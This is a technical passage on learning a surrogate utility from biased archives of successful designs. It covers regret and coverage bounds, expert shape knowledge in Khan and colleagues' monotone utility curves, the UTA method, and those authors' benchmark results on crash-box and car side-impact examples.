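The bound has a short derivation for a single choice. Suppose a is the best design but the search returns b, with a regret of at least L. Then a is truly better than b by at least L, but g scores b at least as high as a, so the errors of g on the two designs must add up to at least L. The average error weights them by p(a) and p(b), which are both at least min p, so it is at least min p · L. An average error below min p · L therefore rules out a regret of L or more. This condition allows slightly more error than the proposition does, which fits the finding by Fluri and colleagues that their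 bound is tight up to a factor of √2. In the example with 1,000 designs, min p · L is 0.001 × 1, so an average error of about 0.001 is just enough to allow the worst possible result.

Under Proposition 3.3, p is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and its states and actions have a total probability below ε. Suppose the engineer tolerates an average error of 0.01, and one very bad crash box makes up 0.5 percent of the examples. A learned function could give this box the top score, be exact everywhere else, and still have an average error of at most 0.005. The search could then return the bad box.

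An outcome-selected sample is the extreme case because it contains no failures. Failures therefore have zero probability under the sampling distribution, and Theorem 3.1 does not apply. If some missing design is bad enough, Proposition 3.3 applies for every positive ε, so reducing the error on an archive of successes can't make that archive safe in this sense.

A better mix of examples does not always help. Corollary 3.4 concerns problems with at least 1/ε bad policies that have no states and actions in common, where ε is the error tolerance. Probabilities add up to 1, so with a tolerance of 0.01 and a hundred bad designs, at least one design must have a probability of 0.01 or less. A learned function can overrate that design and still keep its error within the tolerance. Every distribution is therefore unsafe, including an even one. A hundred bad designs is not many for a crash box with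 dozens of variables.

Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test for safety without regularisation, a set of linear inequalities that p must satisfy. But the inequalities depend on the true reward function, so nobody can calculate them when that function is unknown and has to be learned.

### How much the worst case matters

These theorems show that a harmful function could fit the data, not that an algorithm would learn it. Lukas Fluri likewise writes in his summary of the paper that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is still unclear how much such mismatches explain the failures people see in practice. He calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

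The choice of function family can exclude the harmful candidates. For example, a weighted sum of force, intrusion and mass can't match the engineer's utility on 999 varied designs and then wrongly give one more design the highest value. The hundred-design argument is therefore much less of a concern for simple families. But a simple family can fail in another way, as we saw in the previous section with the archive of three successful crash boxes.

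*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports how often optimising a wrong objective reduced the true reward in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The researchers drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in varying proportions to make ten proxies for the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first but eventually fell. Even without such a drop, the result could still be well short of the best. The figure suggests that the problem is common but not universal. It does not predict how often a particular engineering archive will cause the problem, because the proxies were random mixtures and not functions learned from skewed examples.

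### Coverage

Coverage is how much of the region that the search may visit is represented in the training examples. One can measure it by comparing two probabilities for each design x: q(x), the probability that the search returns it, and p(x), its probability in the sample. Let C be the largest value of q(x)/p(x). Then

average error on the designs the search returns ≤ C × average error on the sample.

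If the search behaved like the sample, C would be 1 and the test error would be a fair guide. In the example with 1,000 designs, the search always returns a design that has a probability of 0.001 under sampling, so C is 1,000. Multiplying C by the average error of 0.001 gives 1, so the error can be as large as the full range, as it is here.

Even if the data cover the design that the search returns, the search may have missed a better one. In an example from *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), a safe option succeeds half the time and a second option 90 percent of the time, but the learned model predicts only 10 percent for the second. All the data come from the safe option, and the model predicts its success rate exactly. But choosing by the model's predictions means taking the safe option, which loses an average of 0.4 successes per choice. Similarly, a model trained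 only on steel crash boxes could underrate a better aluminium one.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include both requirements in one bound. They study a search that makes high-scoring options more likely without always taking the top one, and they subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting distribution. With regret defined on this penalised objective, they prove that

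regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the error on the sample,

where β is the strength of the optimisation. The coverage factor takes in the choices made under the learned function, those made under the true one, and everything on a path between them. The variance appears because an error that is the same for every option changes no choice.

Coverage gets harder as the number of decisions grows. Another example in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* uses strings of n yes-or-no choices, where the model is wrong about only one of the 2ⁿ possible strings. The search picks that string, and the ratio of probabilities is 2ⁿ, or about a million for twenty choices. For the star-shaped crash box with 34 variables, even two settings per variable would give about 17 billion designs.

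If f is known or modelled separately, the examples for g need to cover only the combinations of force, intrusion and mass that the search may produce, not all the shapes that might produce them. But even with only three measurements, an archive of successes can leave large gaps in this coverage.

### A bad ranking can still lead to a good design

Suppose that g gives the best of the 1,000 designs the top score but ranks the other 999 in reverse order. Tau is then −0.996, close to its minimum of −1, but a search that scores all the designs still returns the best one, so the regret is zero. In the first example, tau was 0.996 and the regret was the largest possible.

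Real cases are less extreme, but Khan and colleagues found a near-optimal design on a car side-impact benchmark using a function whose tau was only 0.06. They say that a utility function must also have its maximum in the same place as the expert's.

A practical search can't score every design, so its result also depends on the path it takes. In the reversed example, a method that moves step by step towards higher scores would mostly move away from the best design and find it only by luck. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* that a search can fail even when the global ranking is correct, if the learned function is too rough or its slopes are unstable.

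Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, tested which measures of a surrogate model's accuracy correlate with finding good designs. They trained five kinds of model eight times each, searched for designs with each one, and measured its errors on high-scoring designs kept out of the training data. The correlation between having a low squared error and finding a good design was 0.23 on a task to shape a four-legged robot and −0.24 on a task to find DNA sequences that bind a protein. A measure of how many of the truly best designs the model placed among its own top picks correlated more strongly with finding a good design, at 0.64 and 0.52. These correlations are moderate, so even accuracy about the top designs leaves much of the result unexplained.

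Lyu and colleagues build a theory on this idea. Their error measure is the probability that the learned function ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. The order among poor designs doesn't affect it, so it is correctly zero in the reversed example. But it still averages over the worse designs. In the first example, g ranks the best design above 998 of the other 999, so the measure is only about 0.001 even though the search returns the worst design. Replacing tau with a more relevant average helps, but no average can rule out a rare, badly overrated design.

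### Which region the sample must represent

The bound of Lyu and colleagues contains the distance between the near-optimal designs and the preferred members of the training pairs, and the distance between the remaining designs and the rejected members. They treat the first distance as the main source of error. In one test they trained models on only the worst 60 percent of designs, and the ranking error of all three methods they compared grew with distance from the data. An archive of successes has the opposite skew, so it may lie close to the best designs. But it has no failures to serve as rejected members, so the second distance should matter more.

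Filling this gap with random failures would be inefficient, because a search would never choose most of them. Dandapanthula and colleagues show this in a simple model with one good output and K bad ones, whose utility g overestimates. The starting distribution rarely produces a bad output, and an expert's label corrects g only for the labelled output. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs with a total probability of 0.001. Their theorem implies that, with 95 percent probability, a strong search will still return a substantial share of bad results even after experts label 71,000 typical outputs. About 1,500 labels are enough if the sampling favours outputs that the search could plausibly choose. To identify these outputs, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true function lies within a certain distance of g, which they acknowledge one usually can't verify.

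The crash boxes from the previous section are a small example of this. The engineer's ranking of three successes was consistent with any weight on energy absorption between −1 and 1.5, and the useless light box D beats C for every weight below 1/3. Suppose the archive also held one failure, with an absorption of 0.1 and a lightness of 0.1. Ranking it last only raises the lower limit on the weight from −1 to −0.2, and D still beats C for about a third of the remaining range. The failure adds little because a heavy, weak box would have scored badly anyway. If the failure instead had an absorption of 0.1 and a lightness of 0.6, ranking it below A would require a weight above 0.8. That excludes every weight for which D beats C, because this failure is light but absorbs little energy, and g had been scoring such boxes highly.

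## How can expert knowledge be written into a utility function?

An engineer can state that a crash box should absorb energy even without a stored example of a failure, and an algorithm can then rule out every utility function that contradicts this statement. Statements like "lower is better" or "no gain above this value" are called shape knowledge, which is expert knowledge about the form of the utility function. They concern outcomes, so they remain valid when the next project has different design variables or a different simulator.

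Khan and colleagues build knowledge about the utility function's shape into the family of functions from which the algorithm picks the surrogate utility g. A separate curve converts each measurement to a utility between 0 and 1, and g is a weighted sum of these utilities. The expert's statements fix some parameters of the curves in advance, and the algorithm learns the rest from her ranking.

### One curve per measurement

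The first step puts a measurement y on a common scale:

s = (y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min),

where y_min and y_max are the ends of the range over which the expert's judgement changes. The second step turns s into a utility:

u = min(1, max(0, m · ((s − b)/d)^α)).

The direction m is 1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better. The sloping part of the curve has length d and reaches zero at b, and the exponent α determines its curvature.

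With m = 1, b = 0.2, d = 0.4 and α = 1, the curve is 0 until s = 0.2, rises linearly to 1 at s = 0.6 and stays there. Increasing the exponent α to 2 makes the curve rise slowly at first and steeply later. With m = −1, b = 0.6 and α = 1 again, the curve falls over the same range, staying at 1 until s = b − d = 0.2 and then dropping linearly to 0 at s = b = 0.6.

The printed formula gives this falling curve only if α is 1 or another odd whole number. At s = 0.3, for example, the fraction (s − b)/d is −0.75. With an exponent of 2, squaring gives 0.56, m turns this into −0.56, and the outer max raises it to 0. The same happens at every other s, so the curve is 0 everywhere. With an exponent of 0.5, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. The rising curve has a related fault, since an exponent of 2 lifts it back up to 0.25 at s = 0. This is probably a slip in the notation, because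 Khan and colleagues describe a monotone curve, one that never changes direction. Applying m and the limits before the exponent fixes it:

u = (min(1, max(0, m · (s − b)/d)))^α.

Engineers have used similar curves since at least 1980, when Derringer and Suich published their desirability functions. In the version in *Multiple responses*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, the falling curve works for any positive exponent. Engineers set these curves themselves, whereas Khan and colleagues learn part of each curve from examples.

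The complete surrogate utility for k measurements is

g(y) = w_1·u_1(y_1) + … + w_k·u_k(y_k),

with positive weights w. Negative weights are unnecessary because m already sets the direction.

Suppose the engineer makes three statements about peak force. Each one fixes one parameter.

| Statement | Parameter |
|---|---|
| Lower peak force is better | m = −1 |
| Below 60 kN, a further reduction brings no benefit | y_min = 60 kN |
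| Above 120 kN, every box is equally bad | y_max = 120 kN |

The formula satisfies the second statement only if d is no larger than b. With b = 0.4, d = 0.6 and α = 1, the utility at 60 kN is only 0.67, and it keeps rising until the force drops to 48 kN. Limiting s to the range from 0 to 1 before calculating u would prevent this.

If the expert can't name the two limits, Khan and colleagues allow the lowest and highest observed values to be used instead. This is risky with an archive of successes. If the weakest stored box has an absorption of 0.6, that value becomes y_min, and g scores an absorption of 0.59 no higher than an absorption of 0.

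We still have to learn b, d, α and w for each measurement. For force, intrusion and mass, that makes twelve parameters, compared with three for a plain weighted sum, and the archive may hold only ten crash boxes.

Some preferences are not monotone. In NIST's example of a tyre compound, the hardness should be close to 67.5 and is unacceptable below 60 or above 75. Khan and colleagues point out that the same sum can include other kinds of curve. In their application at Continental, a system that detects when something gets pinched, the sum includes a term for classification quality, with a learned parameter for the balance between missed detections and false alarms.

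### Why a more common formula is harder to restrict

A more common choice for the curve is

u = min(1, max(0, a·s^α + c)).

Here the sign of a sets the curve's direction and its magnitude sets the steepness, so no separate parameter encodes "lower is better". An engineer could restrict a to negative values, but she would also have to change the prior on c. A rising curve that starts at 0 requires c ≤ 0, and with a negative a, any such c makes the curve 0 everywhere.

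Thresholds are also awkward to express. With a = 2.5, c = −0.5 and α = 1, the curve rises between s = 0.2 and s = 0.6. Changing only α to 2 moves the rise to between s = 0.45 and s = 0.77. A statement about where the benefit stops therefore restricts all three parameters. Khan and colleagues add that this curve may never reach 1 and that sensible priors for a and c are hard to choose.

Both formulas can produce many of the same curves. The advantage of the first is that an expert's statement usually corresponds to a single number, which she can set without changing the others.

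### Learning the remaining parameters

The expert's answers, together with the prior, give a posterior over the free parameters. Khan and colleagues keep the whole posterior because the best-fitting setting alone would usually overfit so few examples by matching chance features of the sample.

Calculating the posterior everywhere is impractical, because even ten values for each of twelve parameters give 10¹² combinations. Khan and colleagues instead draw samples with the No-U-Turn sampler, which visits each region of the parameter space roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The sampler treats the current setting as a ball rolling without friction over a landscape where more probable settings are lower. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path until it starts to turn back, and picks a point on the path as the next sample. This covers the space faster than small random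 steps would.

In their experiments, Khan and colleagues ran four such chains in parallel. They stopped when the variation between chains was close to the variation within each chain, or after a million samples, and kept 20,000 of the samples, chosen at random. Each sample is a complete utility function, with its own curves and weights.

Khan and colleagues then scale the weights to add up to 1, so g also lies between 0 and 1. They do this after learning because requiring it during learning would make most combinations of weights invalid. An expert can plot each curve separately and check whether it makes sense. If an archive of successes had led the algorithm to give energy absorption almost no weight, the engineer would have a good chance of noticing.

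### Averaging utilities, not parameters

The search needs a single number for each outcome, but the posterior gives 20,000 functions. Khan and colleagues calculate the outcome's utility under every sampled function and average the results. Averaging the parameters first and using the resulting function would give the same number if the utility is linear in the parameters, but can give a different one when the utility contains thresholds.

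Suppose the engineer's answers leave two equally probable utility curves for energy absorption. One rises from 0 at an absorption of 0.2 to 1 at 0.4, and the other from 0 at 0.6 to 1 at 0.8. Averaging their parameters gives a curve that rises from 0 at 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. Suppose also that absorption and lightness each have a weight of 0.5, and that the utility of lightness equals its value.

| Crash box | Utility at the average parameters | Average utility |
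|---|---|---|
| P: absorption 0.6, lightness 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Q: absorption 0.8, lightness 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

P scores higher than Q under the averaged parameters, because the averaged curve gives P the maximum score for absorption. But the posterior had ruled out that curve. Under the two curves that remain, P is either fully adequate or worthless at absorbing energy, while Q is adequate under both. Q therefore scores higher when the utilities are averaged instead.

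Averaging utilities makes the decision depend on how each utility function is scaled, a weakness that Boutilier (2003) examined. Suppose one of two equally probable functions gives two designs utilities of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 0.6. The first design has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3. Doubling the second function changes none of the preferences it represents, but the second design then has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 puts all the functions on a common range. This convention is reasonable, but an error-free ranking contains no evidence for or against it.

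### Repairing the crash-box example

In the earlier example, the engineer's ranking of three successful boxes allowed any w1 between −1 and 1.5 in g(y) = w1·y1 + y2, where y1 is energy absorption and y2 is lightness. With w1 set to the midpoint of that range, the search selected D, a very light box that absorbs almost no energy.

Now the engineer adds that more absorption is never worse. This rules out negative weights and leaves the range from 0 to 1.5, with a midpoint of 0.75. Box C scores 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.325, and D scores 0.75 × 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.075. The search therefore selects C, which is also better under her true utility.

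This repair is fragile. D still beats C for every weight below 1/3, which is 22 percent of the remaining range, down from 53 percent. When the archive also held the successful box E, the ranking required w1 to be below 0.2. Adding the engineer's statement leaves the range from 0 to 0.2, where D always wins. Knowing the direction doesn't help here because the straight line is still wrong.

Stating the threshold solves that problem. If the engineer says that absorption brings no benefit above 0.5, its curve can rise from 0 at no absorption to 1 at 0.5 and then stay flat. All four stored boxes now get a utility of 1 for absorption, so their ranking depends only on lightness. The ranking therefore gives no information about the weight on absorption, and further successes can't push that weight towards zero. With equal weights of 0.5, C scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. D absorbs 0.1, so its utility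 for absorption is 0.2, and it scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6.

The equal weights are an assumption. D would still win if absorption had less than a quarter of the weight of lightness. If both weights have independent uniform priors between 0 and 1, this has a prior probability of one in eight. Under the logistic model, a long series of consistent answers about lightness would also raise the weight on lightness, but C would still win on average with these priors. To learn how much absorption matters, the algorithm needs an example below the threshold or another statement from the engineer.

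### An older method with the same idea

*Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos, 1982) introduced the UTA method (*utilités additives*), which looks for a sum of monotone curves that reproduces an expert's ranking of reference cases. Slides from the MCDA Summer School (2018), a course on decisions with multiple criteria, list both past and fictitious decisions as sources of these cases. Archives of past decisions are usually skewed. Fictitious cases can fill the gaps, because an engineer can rank invented measurements without running a simulation. For example, she could include a light box that absorbs almost nothing.

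*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski, 2005) explains how UTA calculates its curves. The method divides the range of each measurement into equal intervals and makes the curve straight within each one, so the heights at the breakpoints determine the whole curve. The heights must never decrease from the worst value to the best. Every curve starts at 0, and the heights at the best values add up to 1. Each reference case has two error terms, one for overestimating its utility and one for underestimating it. The algorithm finds the heights that reproduce the ranking with the smallest total error. All these conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

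If the total error is zero, at least one function in the family fits the ranking exactly. Otherwise none does, and the expert can accept the imperfect fit, allow more breakpoints or reconsider her ranking.

Often many functions fit exactly, and choosing one is arbitrary. Greco and colleagues therefore keep them all and report two rankings, one with the preferences that hold under every fitting function and one with those that hold under at least one. For the archive of A, B and C, a weight of 1 on absorption puts C above D, and a weight of 0.1 puts D above C. Both weights fit the engineer's ranking and her statement that more absorption is never worse, so the method would not decide between C and D. She could then compare the two directly. Khan and colleagues assume that she is no longer available during the search, so their method has to decide by averaging.

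UTA is still in use. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) builds on it, and *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) uses similar piecewise-linear curves in a Bayesian method. Khan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first method to combine a utility function restricted by expert knowledge with preference learning and uncertainty estimates. The restriction to monotone sums clearly predates their work, so their contribution is mainly the combination, including its use in an automatic search.

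### What a sum cannot express

Suppose each crash box has one score for a head-on collision and one for an angled collision, and the engineer cares only about the lower of the two. Raising the angled score from 0.2 to 0.8 adds nothing to utility if the head-on score is 0.2, but a lot if the head-on score is 0.8. If utility were a sum of separate curves, one for each score, the same improvement would add the same amount whatever the head-on score was.

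Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that a sum requires independence, which means that if two options have the same value on some measurements, that shared value must not affect which option the expert prefers. Their counterexample is a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They note that many authors blame such cases on a poor choice of measurements. The engineer could accordingly record the lower of the two collision scores as a single measurement with its own curve.

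A utility function that multiplies scores can sometimes be replaced by a sum. If an engineer's utility is y1 × y2 and the scores are positive, log y1 + log y2 ranks the boxes the same way. But no sum of separate terms for each measurement can reproduce the preferences of Khan and colleagues' simulated experts. On the car side-impact problem, the expert's utility multiplies two measurements and adds a term for a third, so how much of the third she would give up to improve the first depends on the second.

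NIST's desirability method combines its curves with a geometric mean, so a single unacceptable measurement makes the overall score zero. If the engineer sets the lower limit for absorption at 0.3, box D scores zero however light it is. With a bounded sum, a box that fails on one measurement can always make up part of the loss on others. The geometric mean suits requirements that a box must meet, but it makes the result very sensitive to where the engineer sets the limit.

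Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that for some monotone preferences, even the best-fitting sum of curves has an error as large as that of random guessing, up to a constant factor. This is a worst case, so we can infer little from it about a typical engineer. Kitch and Shah also cite a study of kidney allocation by Keswani and colleagues (2025) in which half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Unlike a plain weighted sum, a sum of curves can express a threshold on a single measurement.

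Their own method assumes only that the function is monotone, and it learns from overall scores instead of comparisons. It penalises distance from a weighted sum and sets the strength of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. In simulations where the lowest score dominates, as in the collision example, it had a much lower error than linear regression. On hotel ratings, the gain was modest compared with the noise. Monotone neural networks, such as those of Wang and colleagues, also assume that the function is monotone but not that it is a weighted sum.

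But dropping the sum also leaves the algorithm with less guidance where it has no examples. Monotonicity alone doesn't determine whether C or D is better, because C absorbs more but D is lighter.

### When a hard constraint is wrong

Setting m = −1 gives every rising curve a prior probability of zero. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data, so it is also zero, whatever the expert answers. If the true function is one of the excluded curves, the algorithm cannot find it, and more data only lead it to the best of the remaining candidates.

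Suppose the engineer has stated that absorption brings no benefit above 0.5, but she actually values it up to 0.8. She then compares pairs of equally light boxes that absorb 0.55 and 0.75, and picks the second box every time. If the threshold is 0.5, the boxes are equally good and the model gives each of her answers a probability of 0.5. Assume that this probability rises to 0.9 if the threshold is 0.8. If the 0.8 threshold has a prior probability of zero, its probability stays at zero however many answers she gives. With a prior of 1 percent, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so 0.8 is the more probable threshold after eight answers and its probability exceeds 99 percent after sixteen.

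An engineer cannot detect a wrong constraint from the posterior alone, because its probabilities add up to 1 over the permitted functions even if all of them fit badly. The total error in UTA is more useful, since a value above zero shows that no permitted function reproduces the ranking. With the method of Khan and colleagues, the engineer could count how many of her answers the sampled functions get wrong. Both checks work only if the archive contains examples that conflict with the constraint.

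A softer alternative is for the algorithm to favor curves that match the expert's statement but let the data override it. Kliegr's UTA-NM method allows a curve to change direction if this reduces the total error, and it limits overfitting by balancing the error against the curves' simplicity. It needs much more computing time than other UTA methods.

A soft constraint can fail in the opposite way when the sample was selected by outcome. The engineer may be right that absorption matters, even if a straight line fitted to a hundred successful boxes suggests that it doesn't. If the data can override her knowledge, that knowledge may not correct the skew in the sample. A hard constraint therefore makes most sense for statements she is nearly certain of, such as whether a higher measurement is better or worse. For a threshold she has only estimated, a prior that spreads some probability over nearby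 values is safer.

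## How much did expert knowledge help in the experiments with biased samples?

Khan and colleagues tested their method on simulated experts, using both random samples and samples selected by outcome, which they call biased. Giving the method correct facts about the shape of the expert's utility function usually improved the function it learned. On a car-design problem, a search that used these facts came close to the best known design, while a search without them did badly.

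The results come from two versions of the paper. The first is the April 2023 revision of a draft that Khan and colleagues posted in August 2022. It contains the only table of optimisation scores and the only trial in a real engineering process. The second, a four-page version from 2025, repeats the ranking tests with ten trials per setting instead of five and compares the method with other ways of optimising.

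### Four problems and their simulated experts

Two of the four test problems, ZDT3 and DTLZ2, are synthetic. ZDT3 has two outcomes and DTLZ2 has three. *A multi-tier adaptive grid algorithm for the evolutionary multi-objective optimisation* lists 30 design variables for ZDT3 and 12 for DTLZ2.

The other two come from engineering. CAR is a problem of designing a car for side impacts and has seven design variables. *Car side impact design problem*, a documentation page for the software library DESDEO, lists the outcomes as the car's weight, the force on a passenger's pubic bone, and the average velocity of the pillar that withstands the impact. WATER is a planning problem with three design variables. According to *Multiobjective Evolutionary Component Effect on Algorithm behavior* (2023), its five outcomes are the costs of drainage, storage and treatment, the expected cost of flood damage,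 and the expected economic loss from flooding.

Including engineering problems is sensible. Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *An Easy-to-use Real-world Multi-objective Optimization Problem Suite*, warn that synthetic problems often have properties that are rare in practice, so a method that exploits them can look better than it is. But they also note that CAR's equations are approximations fitted to simulation data, so CAR is partly artificial too.

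The simulated experts have the following utility functions, where each outcome y is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Problem | Expert's utility e(y) |
|---|---|
| ZDT3 | 2·min(0.5, y1) · 2·min(0.5, y2) |
| DTLZ2 and CAR | 0.3·y1·y2 + 0.7·(2·min(0.5, y3))² |
| WATER | 0.2·y1·y2 + 0.4·y3·y4 + 0.4·(2·min(0.5, y5))² |

Each term with "min" stops rising halfway along the range, like the engineer's utility for energy absorption in the crash-box example. No sum of separate curves can reproduce the products. In the 2023 version, the exponent in the learned curves is fixed at 1, so they can't match the squares either. Khan and colleagues are therefore deliberately using a misspecified family.

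These utilities rise with every outcome, although the outcomes in CAR are meant to be minimised, as are those in DTLZ2 according to its definition in the software library BoTorch. In CAR, this means the simulated engineer prefers heavier cars that exert more force on the passenger. The results for DTLZ2 suggest that the utilities were used as printed. If utility had fallen as the outcomes rose, every design on the Pareto front would have had a utility of at least 0.87, but the best that Khan and colleagues found among ten million random designs was 0.703. The comparison between models is still fair because they all face the same hidden function, but it is less relevant to real car design than the problem's name suggests.

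### How the archive was made

Khan and colleagues simulate a series of past products by fixing the first design variable at N different values (N = 10, 20 or 50). Each value gives one example. For a random sample, they choose the remaining design variables at random. For a biased sample, they draw 1,000 random designs for each product and keep only the one with the highest true utility.

A stored design is therefore typically among the best 0.1 percent for its product. The archive contains no failures and hardly any mediocre designs, although some products may allow better designs than others. The hidden function then determines the answer to every pairwise comparison without error.

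### Five models, one of which gets the facts

The simplest model, Linear, is a weighted sum of the outcomes. Adaptable uses the curves described in the previous section, but has to learn whether each one rises or falls. Each curve's limits are the ends of the outcome's range.

Informed uses the same curves as Adaptable, but with the correct direction and limits already set. For example, the second outcome of ZDT3 runs from 0 to 8, and the expert gains nothing above 4. Informed starts with 4 as its upper limit, while Adaptable starts with 8 and would have to learn the threshold from the ranking. Adaptable can represent every function that Informed can, so comparing the two is the best way to measure how much the expert's facts helped. The comparison is imperfect because Khan and colleagues scale the weights to add up to 1 only for Informed.

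The last two models are a support vector machine (SVM) and a Gaussian process. Both use a kernel, a formula for how similar two outcomes are, which lets them fit functions of many shapes, including products. Neither uses facts about the expert's preferences, and both run with default settings. If Informed beats them, the reason could be the facts it uses, its simpler family of functions, or both.

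### How well did the models rank designs?

Here is Kendall's tau from the 2025 version, averaged over ten trials. The first number in each cell is for random samples and the second is for biased ones.

| Problem and number of examples | Linear | Adaptable | Informed | SVM | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT3, 10 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.61 |
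| ZDT3, 50 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.95 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.61 |
| DTLZ2, 10 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.81 / −0.07 |
| DTLZ2, 50 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.59 |
| CAR, 10 | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.43 / −0.01 | 0.63 / 0.19 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.15 |
| CAR, 50 | 0.46 / 0.03 | 0.86 / −0.07 | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.72 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.16 |
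| WATER, 10 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.47 | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.35 |
| WATER, 50 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.49 | 0.90 / 0.41 |

With ten random examples, Informed's tau is on average 0.19 higher than Adaptable's over the four problems. With fifty, the difference is only 0.01, so Adaptable seems to learn from a large enough random sample what the expert could have provided. With biased samples, the average difference is 0.21 for ten examples and still 0.17 for fifty. These samples contain only successes, which apparently don't provide the same information, however many there are.

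The benefit varies a lot between problems. With ten examples, Informed has a tau of 0.88 on ZDT3 whether or not the sample is biased. On CAR, bias lowers its tau from 0.63 to 0.19, so the share of pairs in the right order drops from about 82 percent to 60 percent. None of the other models exceeds 0.18 on biased CAR samples of any size. On this problem, correct expert knowledge did not make up for the failures missing from the sample, at least for ranking.

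Khan and colleagues write that Informed is still superior with biased samples, except on CAR. This slightly overstates its advantage, since Adaptable is slightly ahead on DTLZ2 with 20 and 50 examples, and the SVM is slightly ahead on WATER with ten. But these differences are small, and the results vary considerably between trials.

The bias hurt the kernel models most on DTLZ2. With ten examples, the Gaussian process fell from 0.81 to −0.07, slightly worse than an unrelated ranking, while Linear stayed at 0.71. Linear is a weighted sum, so it keeps the same slope outside the archive, which works well if the direction happens to be right.

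More biased examples sometimes made the ranking worse. Informed's tau on DTLZ2 fell from 0.87 with ten examples to 0.77 with twenty, then rose slightly to 0.79 with fifty. On CAR it went from 0.19 to 0.02 and then 0.06, and Linear's tau on WATER rose from 0.43 to 0.50 before falling to 0.30. According to the 2023 version, additional successes make the learned function fit the region they cover at the expense of the rest. The straight line fitted to successful crash boxes had the same problem. In other cases more examples helped, with Informed improving from 0.47 to 0.61 on WATER and the Gaussian process from −0.07 to 0.59 on DTLZ2.

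### Where the kernel models won

On WATER with random samples, both kernel models beat Informed at every sample size. The SVM reached 0.74, 0.84 and 0.92 with 10, 20 and 50 examples, compared with 0.64, 0.68 and 0.79 for Informed. This is probably because products carry 60 percent of the weight in the WATER expert's utility. Kernel models can approximate products, but Informed is a sum of curves and can't, even with the correct directions and limits.

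With biased samples, the better model on WATER differs between the two versions. Informed beats the Gaussian process by 0.61 to 0.41 with fifty examples in the 2025 version, but the Gaussian process is ahead by 0.50 to 0.43 in the 2023 version. Averages over five or ten trials are evidently too noisy to establish a difference of this size.

### The facts needed the full posterior

The 2023 version also compares different ways of using the posterior, including taking only the best-fitting function and averaging the utilities from many sampled functions, as the method normally does. With ten random examples, the tau values were as follows.

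| Problem | Adaptable, best fit | Informed, best fit | Adaptable, averaged | Informed, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| CAR | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| WATER | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

When Khan and colleagues used only the best fit, the expert's facts helped on ZDT3 and CAR but made the ranking worse on DTLZ2 and WATER. When they averaged the utilities, the facts helped on all four problems. The best fit probably overfitted the ten examples. On ZDT3, even the SVM, which used no facts, reached a tau of 0.78, much better than Informed's best fit.

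Averaging the parameters is not a good substitute for averaging the utilities. It roughly halved Informed's tau on ZDT3, to 0.45. For Linear, the choice made little difference, as expected for a function without thresholds.

### What the search found

For the optimisation test in the 2023 version, Khan and colleagues set the first design variable to a value that was not in the archive, as if a new product had arrived. They then used Bayesian optimisation to test 800 designs and calculated the true utility of the design that the learned function scored highest. Each function was learned from ten examples, and the scores are averages over five repetitions.

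| Problem | Sample | Informed | Adaptable | Linear | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | Random | 1 | 0.426 | 0.355 | 1 |
| ZDT3 | Biased | 1 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 1 |
| DTLZ2 | Random | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| DTLZ2 | Biased | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| CAR | Random | 0.806 | 0.585 | 0.497 | 0.816 |
| CAR | Biased | 0.803 | 0.388 | 0.310 | 0.816 |
| WATER | Random | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.413 |
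| WATER | Biased | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.413 |

The upper bound is the highest true utility among ten million random designs. It is approximate because a search can find a better design, which happened in some of the 2025 runs.

The result is most striking on CAR, where biased samples gave a regret relative to this bound of 0.013 for Informed, 0.428 for Adaptable and 0.506 for Linear. Switching from random to biased samples barely lowered Informed's score, but it lowered the scores of the other two by about 0.2.

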